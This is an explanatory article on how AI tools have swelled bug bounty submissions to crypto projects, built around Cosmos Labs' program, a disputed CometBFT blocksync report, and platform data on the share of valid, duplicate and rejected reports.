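# AI-generated bogus bug bounty reports in the crypto industry

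## What is a bug bounty, and why do crypto projects rely on it?

A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws in a product. In the cryptocurrency industry, the product is usually a protocol, the shared software and rules that run a blockchain or a financial service built on one. A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, copied across many independent computers that keep their copies in agreement. A flaw in the protocol can let a thief change the ledger in their favour, and some crypto projects offer as much as a million dollars for a single report. AI has strained these programs. In *Updates to the Cosmos Bug Bounty Program*, Cosmos Labs blamed recent advances in AI for a growing number of reports that break its program's rules.

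Four parties take part in a program. The program owner is the company or foundation behind the software, which writes the rules and pays the rewards. The researcher looks for flaws. The bounty platform, such as HackerOne, Immunefi or HackenProof, is a company that receives and handles reports for many programs. Some owners use more than one platform. The Stellar Development Foundation's *Bug Bounty Program*, for example, directs researchers to Immunefi for flaws in the Stellar network and to HackerOne for flaws in its websites. The operators run the software and must install a fix before it protects anyone. On many blockchains these are validators, who put up tokens as a deposit, check transactions and vote on what to add to the ledger.

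Cosmos is a kit for building blockchains, and Cosmos Labs maintains its main parts. Cosmos Labs describes the Cosmos SDK as the layer for application logic and CometBFT as the layer through which validators agree on each new block. IBC carries messages between chains, and Cosmos EVM lets a chain run programs written for Ethereum. The Cosmos ecosystem has more than 115 public blockchains, according to The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026), and Cosmos Labs has no complete list of them. *The Internet of Blockchains*, on Cosmos Labs' own website, gives a higher figure of more than 200 chains, with $70 billion in assets. Each chain has its own validators, who have to install any fix themselves. The bounty program covering the shared software is about eight years old. Cosmos Labs still ran it through HackerOne in April 2026, and it has been on Immunefi since 22 June.

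### The life of a report

A researcher starts by reading the code or trying to break it on a private copy of the network. Cosmos Labs forbids tests against live networks (Immunefi, 2026). A researcher who finds a flaw writes it up and submits it privately through the platform. Cosmos Labs pays nothing for reports sent by email, and it bars researchers from publishing details until it has fixed the flaw and agreed to disclosure. Immunefi may charge the researcher a fee to submit.

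The report then goes to triage, where someone checks whether the bug is real, new, in scope and serious. Immunefi triages reports for Cosmos, while Cosmos Labs has the final say on severity and has promised an answer within two weeks. Triage normally stops a wrong report, but someone has to read it, and often run its code, to tell that it's wrong.

If the report is valid, the program owner rates the flaw's severity, which largely determines the reward, and writes a fix. Cosmos Labs now puts every security fix into a private code repository first. Chain development teams and major exchanges can get access if they have passed an identity check and run the software in production. Cosmos Labs publishes the fixes at the start of the next month. In the company's example, a researcher reports a flaw on 12 August, the fix reaches the private repository that same week, and the public gets it on 1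 September. Cosmos Labs drops this schedule when it learns that attackers already know about a flaw. As recently as the end of August 2026, the policy in Cosmos Labs' *Bug Bounty Program* relied on silent patches, which are security fixes released without an explanation of what they fix.

Payment and disclosure come last. Cosmos Labs allows itself three to eight weeks to resolve and pay for a report, depending on severity, and requires proof of identity before paying. When it releases the fix publicly, it also publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and credits the researcher. Timelines vary by project, and the Stellar Development Foundation gives its developers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and asks researchers not to disclose it until then.

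### Valid, bogus, duplicate and out-of-scope reports

Triage can end in several ways:

- A valid report describes a real, in-scope security flaw, and the program accepts it.
- A bogus report claims a flaw that does not exist or cannot cause the harm described.
- A duplicate describes a flaw that someone else has already reported.
- An out-of-scope report concerns something the program owner has said it won't pay for.

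Only bogus reports are necessarily wrong about the software. Duplicates are often correct, and even careful researchers file them because they can't see each other's private submissions. Out-of-scope reports can also describe real flaws. Cosmos Labs, for example, won't pay for a flaw in code it hasn't released yet or in a module it no longer maintains. It also excludes reports of memory exhaustion unless the attack uses more than 16 gigabytes. A report is AI-assisted if an AI model found the supposed flaw, wrote the text, or both, and such a report can fall into any of these categories.

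Not all programs sort their reports this way, which makes their figures harder to compare. Cosmos Labs labels findings with no real security consequence "informational". These include documentation mistakes, behaviour that is safe by design, and bugs that the researcher hasn't shown to be harmful. Some informational reports are therefore bogus, and others are true but harmless. Cosmos Labs pays for neither and may exclude people who keep sending them.

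To separate real flaws from imagined ones, programs ask for a proof of concept, meaning working code or steps that show the flaw causing harm in a test setting. The Cosmos rules published by Immunefi are strict. For any flaw rated medium or above, the researcher must start a local network of four nodes (computers running the blockchain software) and attack it as an outsider would. The researcher may make one node malicious if the attack requires it, but must show harm to the network as a whole. Cosmos Labs doesn't accept a unit test, which is a small program that calls one piece of code in isolation. Such a test can skip the checks a real transaction would have to pass, and so appear to prove an attack that nobody could carry out.

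The researcher must also name a measurable sign of the harm, which the people doing triage then check for themselves. For theft, the victim's balance must fall by more than the victim authorized, while the total across the accounts involved stays the same. For a halted chain, the network must go at least 120 seconds without a new block and fail to recover unless someone restarts a node or fixes the software.

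### What a flaw is worth

Immunefi uses a four-level severity scale, critical, high, medium and low, and places flaws on it largely by the harm that a successful attack would do. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has the same four levels but defines them mainly by the share of the network affected. Its page *Program Bug Bounty* lists the thresholds below. ("Slashing" is the penalty that takes away part of a validator's deposit.)

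| Severity | Ethereum: what the flaw could do | Ethereum reward | Cosmos: examples | Cosmos reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Slash over 50% of validators, create unlimited ether, or steal ether from all ordinary accounts | Up to $1,000,000 | Theft of funds; unauthorized minting | $50,000 |
| High | Slash over 33% of validators, or split or take down over 33% of the network | Up to $50,000 | Halt of the whole chain; permanently frozen funds | $4,000 |
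| Medium | Slash over 1% of validators, or split or take down over 5% of the network | Up to $10,000 | Crash of a single node | $1,000 |
| Low | Slash over 0.01% of validators, or split or take down over 0.01% of the network | Up to $2,000 | Leak of sensitive data | $500 |

Top rewards have grown a lot. In late 2020, Cosmos (2020) temporarily raised its reward for a critical flaw in one major release to $5,000 or more. In May 2022, the Ethereum Foundation (2022) raised its maximum to $250,000, and it now offers up to $1 million. The foundation also pays more for flaws that researchers catch early. For its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, it doubles the reward during one stage of testing, before the new code handles real money.

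Most of the money goes to findings with the highest severity rating, so lowering a rating by one level can greatly reduce the reward. A Cosmos researcher whose finding drops from critical to high loses 92% of it. Cosmos Labs may lower a rating by one level if, for example, only a validator could carry out the attack or if it depends on timing outside the attacker's control. Ratings for the same kind of harm also differ between programs. Cosmos Labs rates a halt of the whole chain as high, whereas Immunefi's general scale and the table in HackenProof's *Blockchain protocols* rate a total network shutdown as critical. A researcher and a program owner who agree on all the technical facts can therefore still disagree about the severity, with tens of thousands of dollars at stake.

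### Why crypto flaws cost so much

The first reason is that a thief can turn a flaw directly into money, whereas someone who steals a customer database still has to find a buyer. In August 2026, attackers used an arithmetic error in Cosmos EVM to steal tokens on six blockchains. As The Block explains, they made an account's balance fall below zero, and the software wrapped it around to the largest number it could store, which is 78 digits long. They then sent that balance to accounts holding real tokens. The same error in reverse emptied those accounts and left the attackers with their tokens. Within about five days, they had exchanged what they stole for roughly $5.7 million.

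*Cosmos Labs under fire over disclosure of bug affecting four blockchains* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the blockchain KiiChain lost almost 150 million tokens with a nominal value of over $9 million, and that the thief got just $1.6 million from selling them. Dumping a small project's token crashes its price. Even so, the thief made 32 times the top Cosmos reward. Bounties on the Cosmos scale can't pay as much as theft, but they attract people who would rather be paid legally and who might otherwise not have looked at the code at all.

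Thefts are also hard to reverse. MANTRA, another of the six chains, lost tokens worth about $3.6 million. Its validators halted the chain roughly four hours after the attack began, but the attacker had already moved 94.7% of the tokens to an exchange. The attacker's exchange accounts are now frozen, but MANTRA had recovered nothing by 28 August. Some thefts can be partly reversed. After a separate attack on applications running on the Neutron blockchain, validators paused the Cosmos Hub, the oldest Cosmos chain, for about a day and moved about 1.73 million of its tokens out of the attacker's wallet. The attacker had got $1.8 million out before the pause, according to White in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

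Crypto projects' code is also generally public, which helps both honest researchers and thieves, since neither needs permission to read it. This makes fixes risky too, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. After its loss, KiiChain complained that a public fix "hands the vulnerability to anyone reading the commit" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

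Shared software makes this race harder to win, since one flaw can exist on dozens of chains and each has to install the fix separately. The Cosmos EVM fix changed how nodes compute the ledger, so each chain's validators had to coordinate the switch. MANTRA has 38 independent validators, and the first attack came about 20 hours after the fix went public. The Hacker News (2026) reported that operators who couldn't upgrade immediately were to halt their chains instead. *Preventive Response to Cosmos EVM incident* (Carrera, 2026) reports that the XRPL EVM sidechain halted on 23 August and lost nothing. But Cosmos Labs first had to find all the chains using Cosmos EVM, and during the response it discovered 11 it hadn't known about.

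Cosmos isn't unusual in this. In 2023 the security firm Halborn found serious flaws in Dogecoin, Litecoin, Zcash and other networks, and estimated that they put about $25 billion at risk. Fortune (2023) reported that developers at Dogecoin and Zcash released fixes but warned that the flaws would remain until operators installed the fixes.

### Why the system worked

A bounty is cheap compared with losses like these. The owner pays only for valid reports, and researchers earn nothing for searches that find no bugs. The owner still has to triage every report, but for years that work was limited because a plausible report took skill and time to write. You had to understand the code well enough to describe an attack on it, and most people who understood it that well would notice if the attack didn't work.

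Suppose a bug report takes 40 hours and the researcher values their time at $50 an hour. The attempt costs $2,000, so for a $50,000 reward it's worth making only if the chance of success is above 4%. If a tool can produce an equally plausible report for $5, the break-even chance falls to one in 10,000, and the person submitting it has very little reason to check whether it's true.

When reports took a lot of work to write, programs could give each one expert attention. For its 2020 release, Cosmos had the security firm Trail of Bits evaluate every report. The Ethereum Foundation now asks researchers to allow up to a week for a reply, citing the increase in AI submissions.

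## What did crypto firms report in April 2026?

On 21 April 2026, Barry Plunkett, co-CEO of Cosmos Labs, wrote that submissions to the Cosmos bug bounty program were up 900% from a year earlier, with 20 to 50 arriving every day. He wrote that both valid and invalid reports had risen a lot and that "AI is changing the way that bug bounty programs must operate." The news site Cointelegraph reported this the next day and added comments from Kadan Stadelmann, a blockchain developer at Komodo Platform, who also said that AI had sharply increased the number of reports and that many of them were wrong. The claim that AI was flooding crypto bounties with bad reports is based on statements from these two people.

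An increase of 900% means ten times as many reports, so Cosmos Labs would have been getting two to five a day in early 2025. It now gets 600 to 1,500 a month. If each report takes half an hour to triage, that's 10 to 25 hours of work a day, up from 1 to 2.5.

Plunkett didn't say how many of the new reports were bogus, so *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (Gülen, 2026) has a stronger headline than his statement supports. Suppose Cosmos Labs used to get three reports a day and one in ten was valid, or nine a month. With ten times as many reports, the number of valid ones could have grown to 90 a month or only to 18, and Plunkett's statement fits both. If it grew to 90, AI would be finding many real flaws and Cosmos Labs would mainly need more staff. If it grew to 18, only one report in 50 would be valid.

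Cosmos Labs also doesn't explain in the statement how it knows that AI caused the increase. It's a reasonable guess, since plausible reports have become so easy to produce, but a tenfold rise could have other causes, such as more people looking for flaws. Gülen has figures for only one crypto program, Plunkett's. Gülen also cites the open-source tool curl, which ended its bounty in January over "AI slop", and HackerOne, which counted 7% more valid reports across all its customers in 2025 than in 2024.

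Plunkett also had a reason to bring up the volume, since he was defending the program against a bounty hunter's public complaint. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the complaint shows what a count of "invalid" reports can include.

### The complaint

Gülen doesn't name the bounty hunter. It was almost certainly Doyeon Park, a security researcher who went public around the same time with a flaw in CometBFT, the software through which Cosmos validators agree on new blocks. The date fits, and so does the subject. Plunkett's reply opens by saying that the reported problem "is not a security vulnerability", that it's a bug the team will fix in due course, and that it puts neither consensus, liveness nor funds at risk. (Liveness is a chain's ability to keep adding blocks.)

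The dispute had been running for two months by then:

- 22 February: Park reports a flaw.
- 23 February: the Cosmos team answers that the attack isn't feasible.
- 4 March: Park files a second report, and the program marks it as spam.
- 6 March: Cosmos lowers its rating of a similar flaw from 2025, from medium to informational.
- 21 April: Park's disclosure is in the news, and Plunkett responds.
- 4 May: a new CometBFT release includes what is probably the fix.

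Uçar's *Cosmos hit by $8 billion node freeze vulnerability*, which quotes Park's post at length, gives the dates of Park's two reports. According to Bitcoin Sistemi's *A Serious Security Vulnerability Has Been Discovered in an Altcoin*, the report marked as spam concerned a different and more serious flaw than the one Park published, and Park says nobody reviewed it technically before dismissing it. The coverage doesn't describe the more serious flaw.

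According to Park, the developers responded to the first report by saying that nobody could exploit the flaw and asking Park to post the report publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. They refused to explain their reasoning in detail, and they didn't reply when Park sent a proof of concept that worked at the network level. This is only Park's account, but if the developers did ask for a public post, they were treating the report as an ordinary bug, and it's hard to see the eventual disclosure as a breach of confidence. Park held back the exploit code and advised validators not to restart their nodes until a fix arrived.

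None of the sources say that Park used AI. The two stories ran together because Plunkett answered Park's complaint partly by describing the flood.

### How a node gets stuck

A node that is new or has been offline has to download the blocks it missed before it can take part. CometBFT calls this stage blocksync. The node asks its peers, the nodes it's connected to, which blocks they have. Its target is the highest block number that any of them reports. Once it has downloaded everything up to that block, it switches to consensus mode, in which a validator can vote.

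The 2025 flaw that Cosmos re-rated, CVE-2025-24371, shows how a dishonest peer can abuse this (a CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws). OSV's *CometBFT allows a malicious peer to make node stuck in blocksync* (2025) gives an example in which the peer reports that its latest block is number 2000, which doesn't exist, then immediately reports 1001. Honest nodes only report rising numbers, and CometBFT didn't check for a falling one, so the victim keeps trying to reach block 2000. Disconnecting the peer doesn't help, because the software no longer has a record of who supplied the false number and never recalculates the target. The operator has to turn up the logging, work out which peer sent the number and ban it.

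Cosmos fixed that flaw in February 2025. Park's flaw also occurs during blocksync and has the same effect. A node already in consensus mode keeps running normally, but one that restarts and connects to a malicious peer may be unable to rejoin the network.

Cosmos' *Changelog* (2026) lists the likely fix for Park's flaw under version 0.39.2 as "Prevent maxPeerHeight poisoning". The name suggests a defence against peers that falsely report their highest block, but the entry doesn't credit Park or mention security. If it is the same flaw, Cosmos fixed it within two weeks of the disclosure, after leaving it unfixed for the previous two months.

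### Was it a security flaw?

Park and Plunkett agreed that nobody could use the flaw to steal any of the $8 billion in the headlines, which is the value of everything on the affected chains. They disagreed about liveness, the chains' ability to keep producing blocks. Plunkett saw no risk to it, but Batycka reports in *Cosmos researcher drops high‑severity CometBFT zero‑day securing over $8B* that Park warned of halted or delayed block production on several chains.

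A CometBFT chain stops if validators with at least a third of the voting power stop voting. On a chain with 100 equal validators, an attacker would have to trap 34 of them at once, each while it was catching up. This looks impractical on an ordinary day, when very few validators restart, but it might be easier after an upgrade, when most of them restart together. It is unclear from the coverage whether the "network-level" proof of concept stopped a whole test chain or trapped a single node. Plunkett's position seems to me stronger for the chain as a whole, but "no risk" is less convincing for the operator of a stuck node.

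Part of the quarrel came from two ways of measuring harm. Park rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10, or high, on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-24371 Detail*, in the US government's database of such flaws, shows the same score for the 2025 flaw, which came from GitHub. The breakdown of that score lists a high impact on the affected system's availability and no impact on other systems. Someone can accept the 7.1 and still agree with Plunkett that the chain is safe, because the score measures harm to the node and Cosmos mostly cares about the network.

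However, Cosmos Labs' published policy, as it stood on 10 April, could be read as supporting Park's view. It listed "limited denial-of-service" as an example of a low-severity flaw and a node halt that requires elevated permissions as an example of a medium one. Denial of service means stopping a system from working, and a node that can't finish syncing isn't working. The attacker needs no special permissions to connect as a peer. A researcher reading the policy could fairly expect a rating of low or medium.

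GitLab's *GHSA-hg58-rf2h-6rr7* (2024) describes an earlier CometBFT flaw that let a malicious peer trap a syncing node, and recommends that everyone install the patch. That flaw was worse, since it could also crash the node or leave it in an invalid state. The 2025 flaw was a closer match. Cosmos had rated it medium, with "considerable" impact.

On 6 March, twelve days after Park's first report, Cosmos downgraded the bug to informational, with "negligible" impact. "We've made a mistake and over-rated the criticality of this bug," Cosmos wrote in a note added to its advisory. Park objected that the downgrade contradicted the standards of MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, and FIRST, which maintains CVSS.

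The timing looks bad, but the dates also fit an innocent explanation. A team that receives a report like Park's will naturally look up how it rated the last one, and may decide that the old rating was too high. It may also find the old rating inconvenient. I find the reasoning in the revised advisory weak. It adds that operators can avoid the problem by not connecting to a malicious peer during blocksync. An operator who connects only to trusted nodes can do that, but someone joining a public network usually can't tell in advance which peers are malicious. The advisory's own workaround also starts after the node is already stuck.

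The re-rating didn't reach every database. OSV now lists the effect on availability as low, but NVD still listed it as high when it last updated its entry on 14 April. An operator who looked up the old flaw to judge how serious the new one was would have got a different answer depending on which database they checked.

Cosmos Labs has since made its narrower view explicit. The program is now on Immunefi, where its page, *Cosmos* (2026), rates an attack on a single node as medium only if the node adds no new blocks and answers no requests for at least 120 seconds while the rest of the network advances. A node trapped in blocksync may well keep answering status requests, in which case a report like Park's would probably now count as informational and earn nothing. The rule is at least clear enough for researchers to test against before submitting.

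Park's first report described a real bug, which Cosmos Labs acknowledged and promised to fix, but the program still rejected it. A count that sorts reports only as valid or invalid would list it as invalid, along with reports of flaws that an AI model made up. Nobody outside Cosmos Labs can tell how many of the 20 to 50 daily reports describe real bugs that the program rejected.

The program could still respond quickly to a report with an obvious and serious effect. On 8 January, six weeks before Park's report, someone reported a flaw that let a dishonest participant push forward the timestamp on blocks, which many applications on a chain rely on. A timeline published by Endor Labs, a software security company, shows that the core team confirmed the flaw in under twelve hours, finished a patch three days later, warned partners the day after that and released the fix on 23 January. Park's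 report was near the boundary between a bug and a security flaw, so it needed longer thought, and a tenfold increase in volume leaves less time for that.

### What Cosmos Labs changed

Along with his figures, Plunkett announced that Cosmos Labs would score submissions more strictly, give priority to researchers it trusted, and work with other providers to improve triage. All three changes are ways to save time by choosing which reports to read carefully. The drawback of giving priority to trusted researchers is that a newcomer who finds a real flaw has to wait behind them.

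Cosmos Labs also rewrote the program's rules. The announcement, signed by engineering manager Alex Johnson, is undated, but it lists HackerOne as the place to submit reports, so it must predate the program's opening on Immunefi on 22 June. Cosmos Labs asks researchers to provide a valid proof of concept and avoid duplicate, out-of-scope and merely informational reports. People who repeatedly send low-quality reports or contact the team through unofficial channels can lose their rewards or their place in the program.

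Some of this is hard to follow in practice. Researchers can't always tell that a report is a duplicate, and Park found that the boundary between low severity and informational can change.

In the same announcement, Cosmos Labs gave the program's "response efficiency" as 98%. That figure doesn't show whether the responses were correct. For example, the program wrongly rejected Park's first report within a day.

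The June move to Immunefi brought the outside triage that Plunkett had promised, along with stricter demands for proof. Cosmos Labs then made a bigger change to how it handles fixes. In April, the severity rating helped decide whether a fix went out quietly in a public release or privately to key operators first, so a wrong rating was dangerous. For example, The Block reports that before the August theft from six Cosmos EVM chains, Cosmos Labs had released the fix publicly after concluding that live funds were safe.

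Cosmos Labs now uses private repositories for every fix, which removes that choice. Under its *bug bounty* policy as of 2 October, chain teams with access get the cause of the flaw, its possible impact and any tests that reproduce it, and decide for themselves how urgently to act. The rating therefore matters less once Cosmos Labs accepts that something is a security flaw, but this doesn't help with a report that the program has dismissed as an ordinary bug or spam.

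The October policy also sets penalties for publishing early, which the April version banned without specifying a punishment. A first offence normally brings a written warning, and a second brings three months without bounties or advance notice of flaws. A pattern of offences, or a single disclosure meant to cause harm, brings a permanent block. Cosmos Labs can skip steps in serious cases. It still pays any bounty the researcher has earned on the report in question and accepts reports from people it has blocked. Appeals go to an address independent of the team that imposed the penalty.

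These penalties depend on a disclosure date. If Cosmos Labs doesn't give the researcher one, the date of the monthly release that contains the fix applies. A researcher whose report the program has rejected may have neither date, and the policy has no rule for how long that person should wait before publishing.

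## How many reports arrive, and how many are bogus?

Report volume has grown less across whole bounty platforms than in Cosmos Labs' program, where it rose tenfold. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Immunefi's volume rose 136% in the first nine months of 2026. If Cosmos Labs still gets as many reports as it did in April, its program alone receives 10 to 25% as many as all of HackenProof.

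Platforms that mostly serve other industries have had similar growth. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's third quarter was its busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter. Those percentages imply that the second quarter was already at almost 1.9 times the level of the previous summer, so most of the growth came before July. Bugcrowd wrote in March that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives a rise of 453% since October 2025 for the security company's bounty program, which covers WordPress plugins and themes.

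The growth began before this year's AI models. Reports to Intigriti, another bounty platform, increased by 328% between 2022 and 2025 (Jenkins, *Common AI misconceptions debugged!*, 2026). Reports to an individual program can also grow faster than reports to a platform. The software company Elastic received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in the previous two years combined (Elastic, *Agents vs. agents*, 2026).

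Some published figures cover only valid reports, and these have grown much more slowly. Valid reports to HackerOne rose 7% in 2025, to about 85,000. HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 for the year to June 2026. Immunefi confirmed and paid for 18% more reports in July, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026).

| Platform or program | Period | Baseline | Change | What it counts |
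|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Labs | April 2026 | A year earlier | +900% | All reports |
| HackenProof | Third quarter of 2026 | December 2025 | +140% | All reports |
| Immunefi | First nine months of 2026 | Unclear | +136% | All reports |
| Immunefi, in The Block | July 2026 | Unclear | +18% | Confirmed and paid reports |
| HackerOne | 2025 | 2024 | +7% | Valid reports |
| HackerOne, from Lee | Third quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2025 | +130% | All reports |
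| Bugcrowd | Three weeks to 10 March 2026 | Start of the three weeks | +334% | Reports in the queue, with some exclusions |
| Wordfence | Spring 2026 | October 2025 | +453% | All reports |
| Intigriti, from Jenkins | 2025 | 2022 | +328% | All reports |

Bugcrowd's figure measures how much its queue grew over three weeks, and a queue can grow much faster than the number of reports arriving. Suppose a team has 300 reports waiting, and receives and clears 100 a day. If arrivals rise by half, to 150 a day, an extra 1,050 reports pile up in three weeks and the queue grows by 350%. Bugcrowd also left out legitimate reports that researchers had produced in the traditional way, so the figure mainly describes the part of the queue it was worried about. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported this as a fourfold rise in submissions during March, but Bugcrowd published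 its post on 10 March, so the three weeks must have begun in mid-February.

Wordfence's figure of a 453% increase doesn't match its own monthly reports. In those reports, submissions rose from 486 in October 2025 to a peak of 1,718 in March 2026, an increase of 254%. A 453% increase to that peak would have had to start from about 310 submissions a month. Wordfence may have compared a quiet week with a busy one.

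### What share is bogus?

None of these platforms publishes a percentage for bogus reports alone. In crypto, HackenProof's *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* comes closest, stating that most raw submissions are duplicates, out of scope or false positives. It gives no number for any of the three, and it advertises a service that filters them out. Immunefi's 18% and 136% can't be used to calculate a validity rate because they cover different periods.

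Wordfence has the best public data. Its monthly reports sort every submission into four groups, and the percentages below come from those counts.

| Month | Reports | Accepted | Out of scope | Rejected | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 438 | 27% | 45% | 22% | 6% |
| October 2025 | 486 | 30% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| December 2025 | 759 | 20% | 43% | 26% | 11% |
| January 2026 | 897 | 17% | 44% | 31% | 8% |
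| March 2026 | 1,718 | 19% | 18% | 44% | 20% |
| April 2026 | 1,288 | 14% | 13% | 44% | 29% |

Between October and April, total reports from WordPress researchers rose by 165%, but accepted reports rose by only 24%, from 145 to 180. Rejections rose from 102 to 572 and duplicates from 47 to 371.

The share of reports that Wordfence rejected doubled, but the share that were bogus may not have. Wordfence doesn't define "rejected" in these reports, and the group could include real bugs with no security consequence or with too little evidence. The number of out-of-scope reports also fell from 396 to 306 between January and March, while the total number of reports almost doubled. Researchers could have become much better at reading the rules within two months, but a change in Wordfence's scope or sorting seems at least as likely. Together, rejected and out-of-scope reports made up 60% of the total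 in October and 57% in April.

The clearer change was a rise in the share of duplicates. Accepted reports and duplicates together made up 40% of the total in October and 43% in April, but duplicates grew from a quarter of that combined group to two thirds. Lee's explanation is that several researchers run AI code-scanning tools on the same public repositories and report the same findings. That should affect crypto badly, since most of its code is public. Patchstack, which also runs a bounty program for WordPress software, has had large spikes in duplicates too, along with more reports that don't meet its requirements.

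HackerOne and Intigriti both say the quality of reports hasn't declined. In a press release this spring, HackerOne said submissions had grown 76% in a year, reaching a record in March. It had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, the same rate as before. The other 75% would include duplicates and out-of-scope reports as well as bogus ones, but the release doesn't break them down.

HackerOne's counts of valid reports are hard to reconcile with a steady share of submissions being valid. It counted 85,000 valid reports in calendar 2025 and 92,194 in the year to June 2026. Both periods include the second half of 2025, so HackerOne had about 7,200 more valid reports in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. If the 2025 reports were spread evenly over the year, that's an increase of about 17%. With 76% more submissions and a steady valid share, the increase should have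 been closer to 76%.

There may be innocent explanations. HackerOne may define "valid" and "exploitable" differently or have used different rules for the two annual counts, and some spring reports may still have been waiting for triage in June. The 76% may also describe March better than the whole half-year. But payouts also point to the lower figure. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says they rose 26% in the first half of 2026. The evidence for a steady 25% is weaker than the press release suggests.

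Jenkins, Intigriti's head of product, says the company's validity rate dipped in 2024 and has been steady since the start of 2025. Jenkins doesn't publish the overall rate, but says about 15% of a new researcher's reports have historically been valid. Newcomers' share of reports has grown since early 2025, and they now send as many as established researchers do. That alone should have lowered the overall rate. For example, if 40% of established researchers' reports were valid and 15% of newcomers' were, the overall rate would fall from 34% to 28% as newcomers went from a quarter of all reports to half. Since the rate stayed level, either one of the groups must have improved or the gap between them must be small.

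Even if the share of valid reports stays the same, a rise in volume leaves more invalid ones to review. If a platform goes from 1,000 reports a month to 2,300 and a quarter are valid each month, the number of invalid reports rises from 750 to 1,725. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that valid submissions had always been a fairly small share at the security company's own program, and that AI made the ratio dramatically worse.

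### Which reports did AI write?

Nobody can reliably count AI-written reports, partly because a finished report contains little evidence of how it was made. A report will look machine-made if a researcher finds the flaw by hand and has a chatbot tidy up the English. It won't if an AI agent finds the flaw and the researcher rewrites the text, even though AI did the more important part of the work.

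Platforms therefore look for indirect signs of AI use. Bugcrowd lists thin evidence, templated text and signs that nobody checked the claim. These are good reasons to distrust a report, but they pick out careless AI use. A careful AI-assisted report passes as human work, so any sample of "AI reports" collected this way will look worse than AI-assisted reports as a whole. Human reports can also be thin and formulaic, such as those that consist of unedited output from a conventional vulnerability scanner.

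Wordfence asks researchers whether they used AI at any point in their research, from a quick query to a fully automated search. In the first full week of tracking, in late 2025, researchers said they had for 16% of reports, and by spring the share was about 66%. AI use doesn't affect the reward, so researchers have no financial reason to lie, though some may worry that admitting it will count against them.

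Applying those shares to Wordfence's monthly totals gives roughly 120 AI-assisted reports in December and 850 in April, while reports without AI fell from about 640 to 440. These are only estimates, since the 16% comes from a single week, but they suggest that AI-assisted reports account for all of the growth. Some people who used to work without AI have probably also switched to it, so some of the 850 reports would likely have been submitted anyway.

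Open-source maintainers often have to judge for themselves whether a report is AI-written. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes a maintainer who handles 20 to 40 security reports a week and considers almost all of them AI-written. This is a useful description of one person's week, but there is no way to check the maintainer's classification.

Whether AI wrote a report is also a poor guide to whether the report is valid. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* counted more than 1,100 submissions from "hackbots", automated agents that look for flaws, in the period covered by HackerOne's 2025 report. Nearly half were valid, about twice the rate HackerOne gives for findings in general. The operators of those early bots were probably more skilled than the average person with an AI subscription today, but rejecting every automated submission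 would have discarded about 500 valid reports.

### What happened in February 2026?

In Lee's timeline for HackerOne, January 2026 is the "human-only submission era" and AI-driven volume begins in February. Lee attributes an industry-wide surge of more than 100% to the more advanced models and tools released that month. Lee doesn't name any, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was among them. Better models could plausibly cause such a surge, because an agent that can read a whole repository and write up its findings removes most of the work of producing a report.

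Reports also jumped at the other platforms at roughly the same time. Bugcrowd's three bad weeks started in mid-February, and Intigriti's submissions peaked that month. At Wordfence, reports rose 20% in February, to 1,078, and another 59% in March. Because these companies have different customers and pay different rewards, jumps within a few weeks of each other are more likely to have a common cause than to result from separate decisions by each company.

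"Human-only" is an exaggeration, though. HackerOne had already received its hackbot submissions by then, and Wordfence's researchers were reporting AI use in November. Wordfence's volume had also been climbing since the autumn, reaching 746 reports in November, 54% more than in October. Intigriti noticed a spike in first-time submitters from September 2025. February looks like a sharp acceleration of something already under way.

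Almost all of the growth in Wordfence's reports came from having more researchers. It had 99 active researchers in October and 321 in March, while the average number of reports per researcher rose only from 4.9 to 5.4. Intigriti's February peak, by contrast, came mainly from researchers each sending more reports. Newcomers there now submit almost twice as many in their first 30 days as newcomers did a year earlier.

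More newcomers and better AI can both explain the increase, because AI makes it easier to start bug hunting. Jenkins infers this too, but concedes that submission data alone can't prove that AI caused the increase. Some of the newcomers may be fake accounts. Bugcrowd linked a number of offending accounts to security firms that appeared to be training AI systems on its triage decisions. The firms sent low-detail reports from several fake accounts and used each verdict as feedback. They don't need the reports to be right, since rejections are also useful training data.

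Higher rewards are an alternative explanation in some places. From at least February until 6 April, Wordfence doubled its bounties for the most dangerous flaws and offered further bonuses. Accepted reports of such flaws rose from 22 in January to 56 in March, and total submissions dropped by a quarter in April, when the offer ended. The promotion may have contributed to the March peak, but it can't explain the rise in November. Wordfence's average payment per accepted report was also lower in March ($196) than in October ($268).

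HackerOne's 26% growth in payouts is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because total payouts rise whenever researchers find more flaws, even if no program raises its rewards. Sprague also points out that the number of programs accepting reports about AI products doubled in two years, which gives researchers more to investigate, but that increase was too gradual to explain a surge in three weeks.

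New AI tools are the most likely main cause of the February jump, but it is much less certain how much of the total increase they caused. There is no public monthly series like Wordfence's for crypto.

### How much work is this?

The burden depends heavily on how long each report takes. The estimate of 10 to 25 working hours a day for Cosmos Labs assumes 30 minutes per report, a figure the company hasn't published. Over a seven-day week, that comes to 70 to 175 hours, or the work of about two to four full-time employees.

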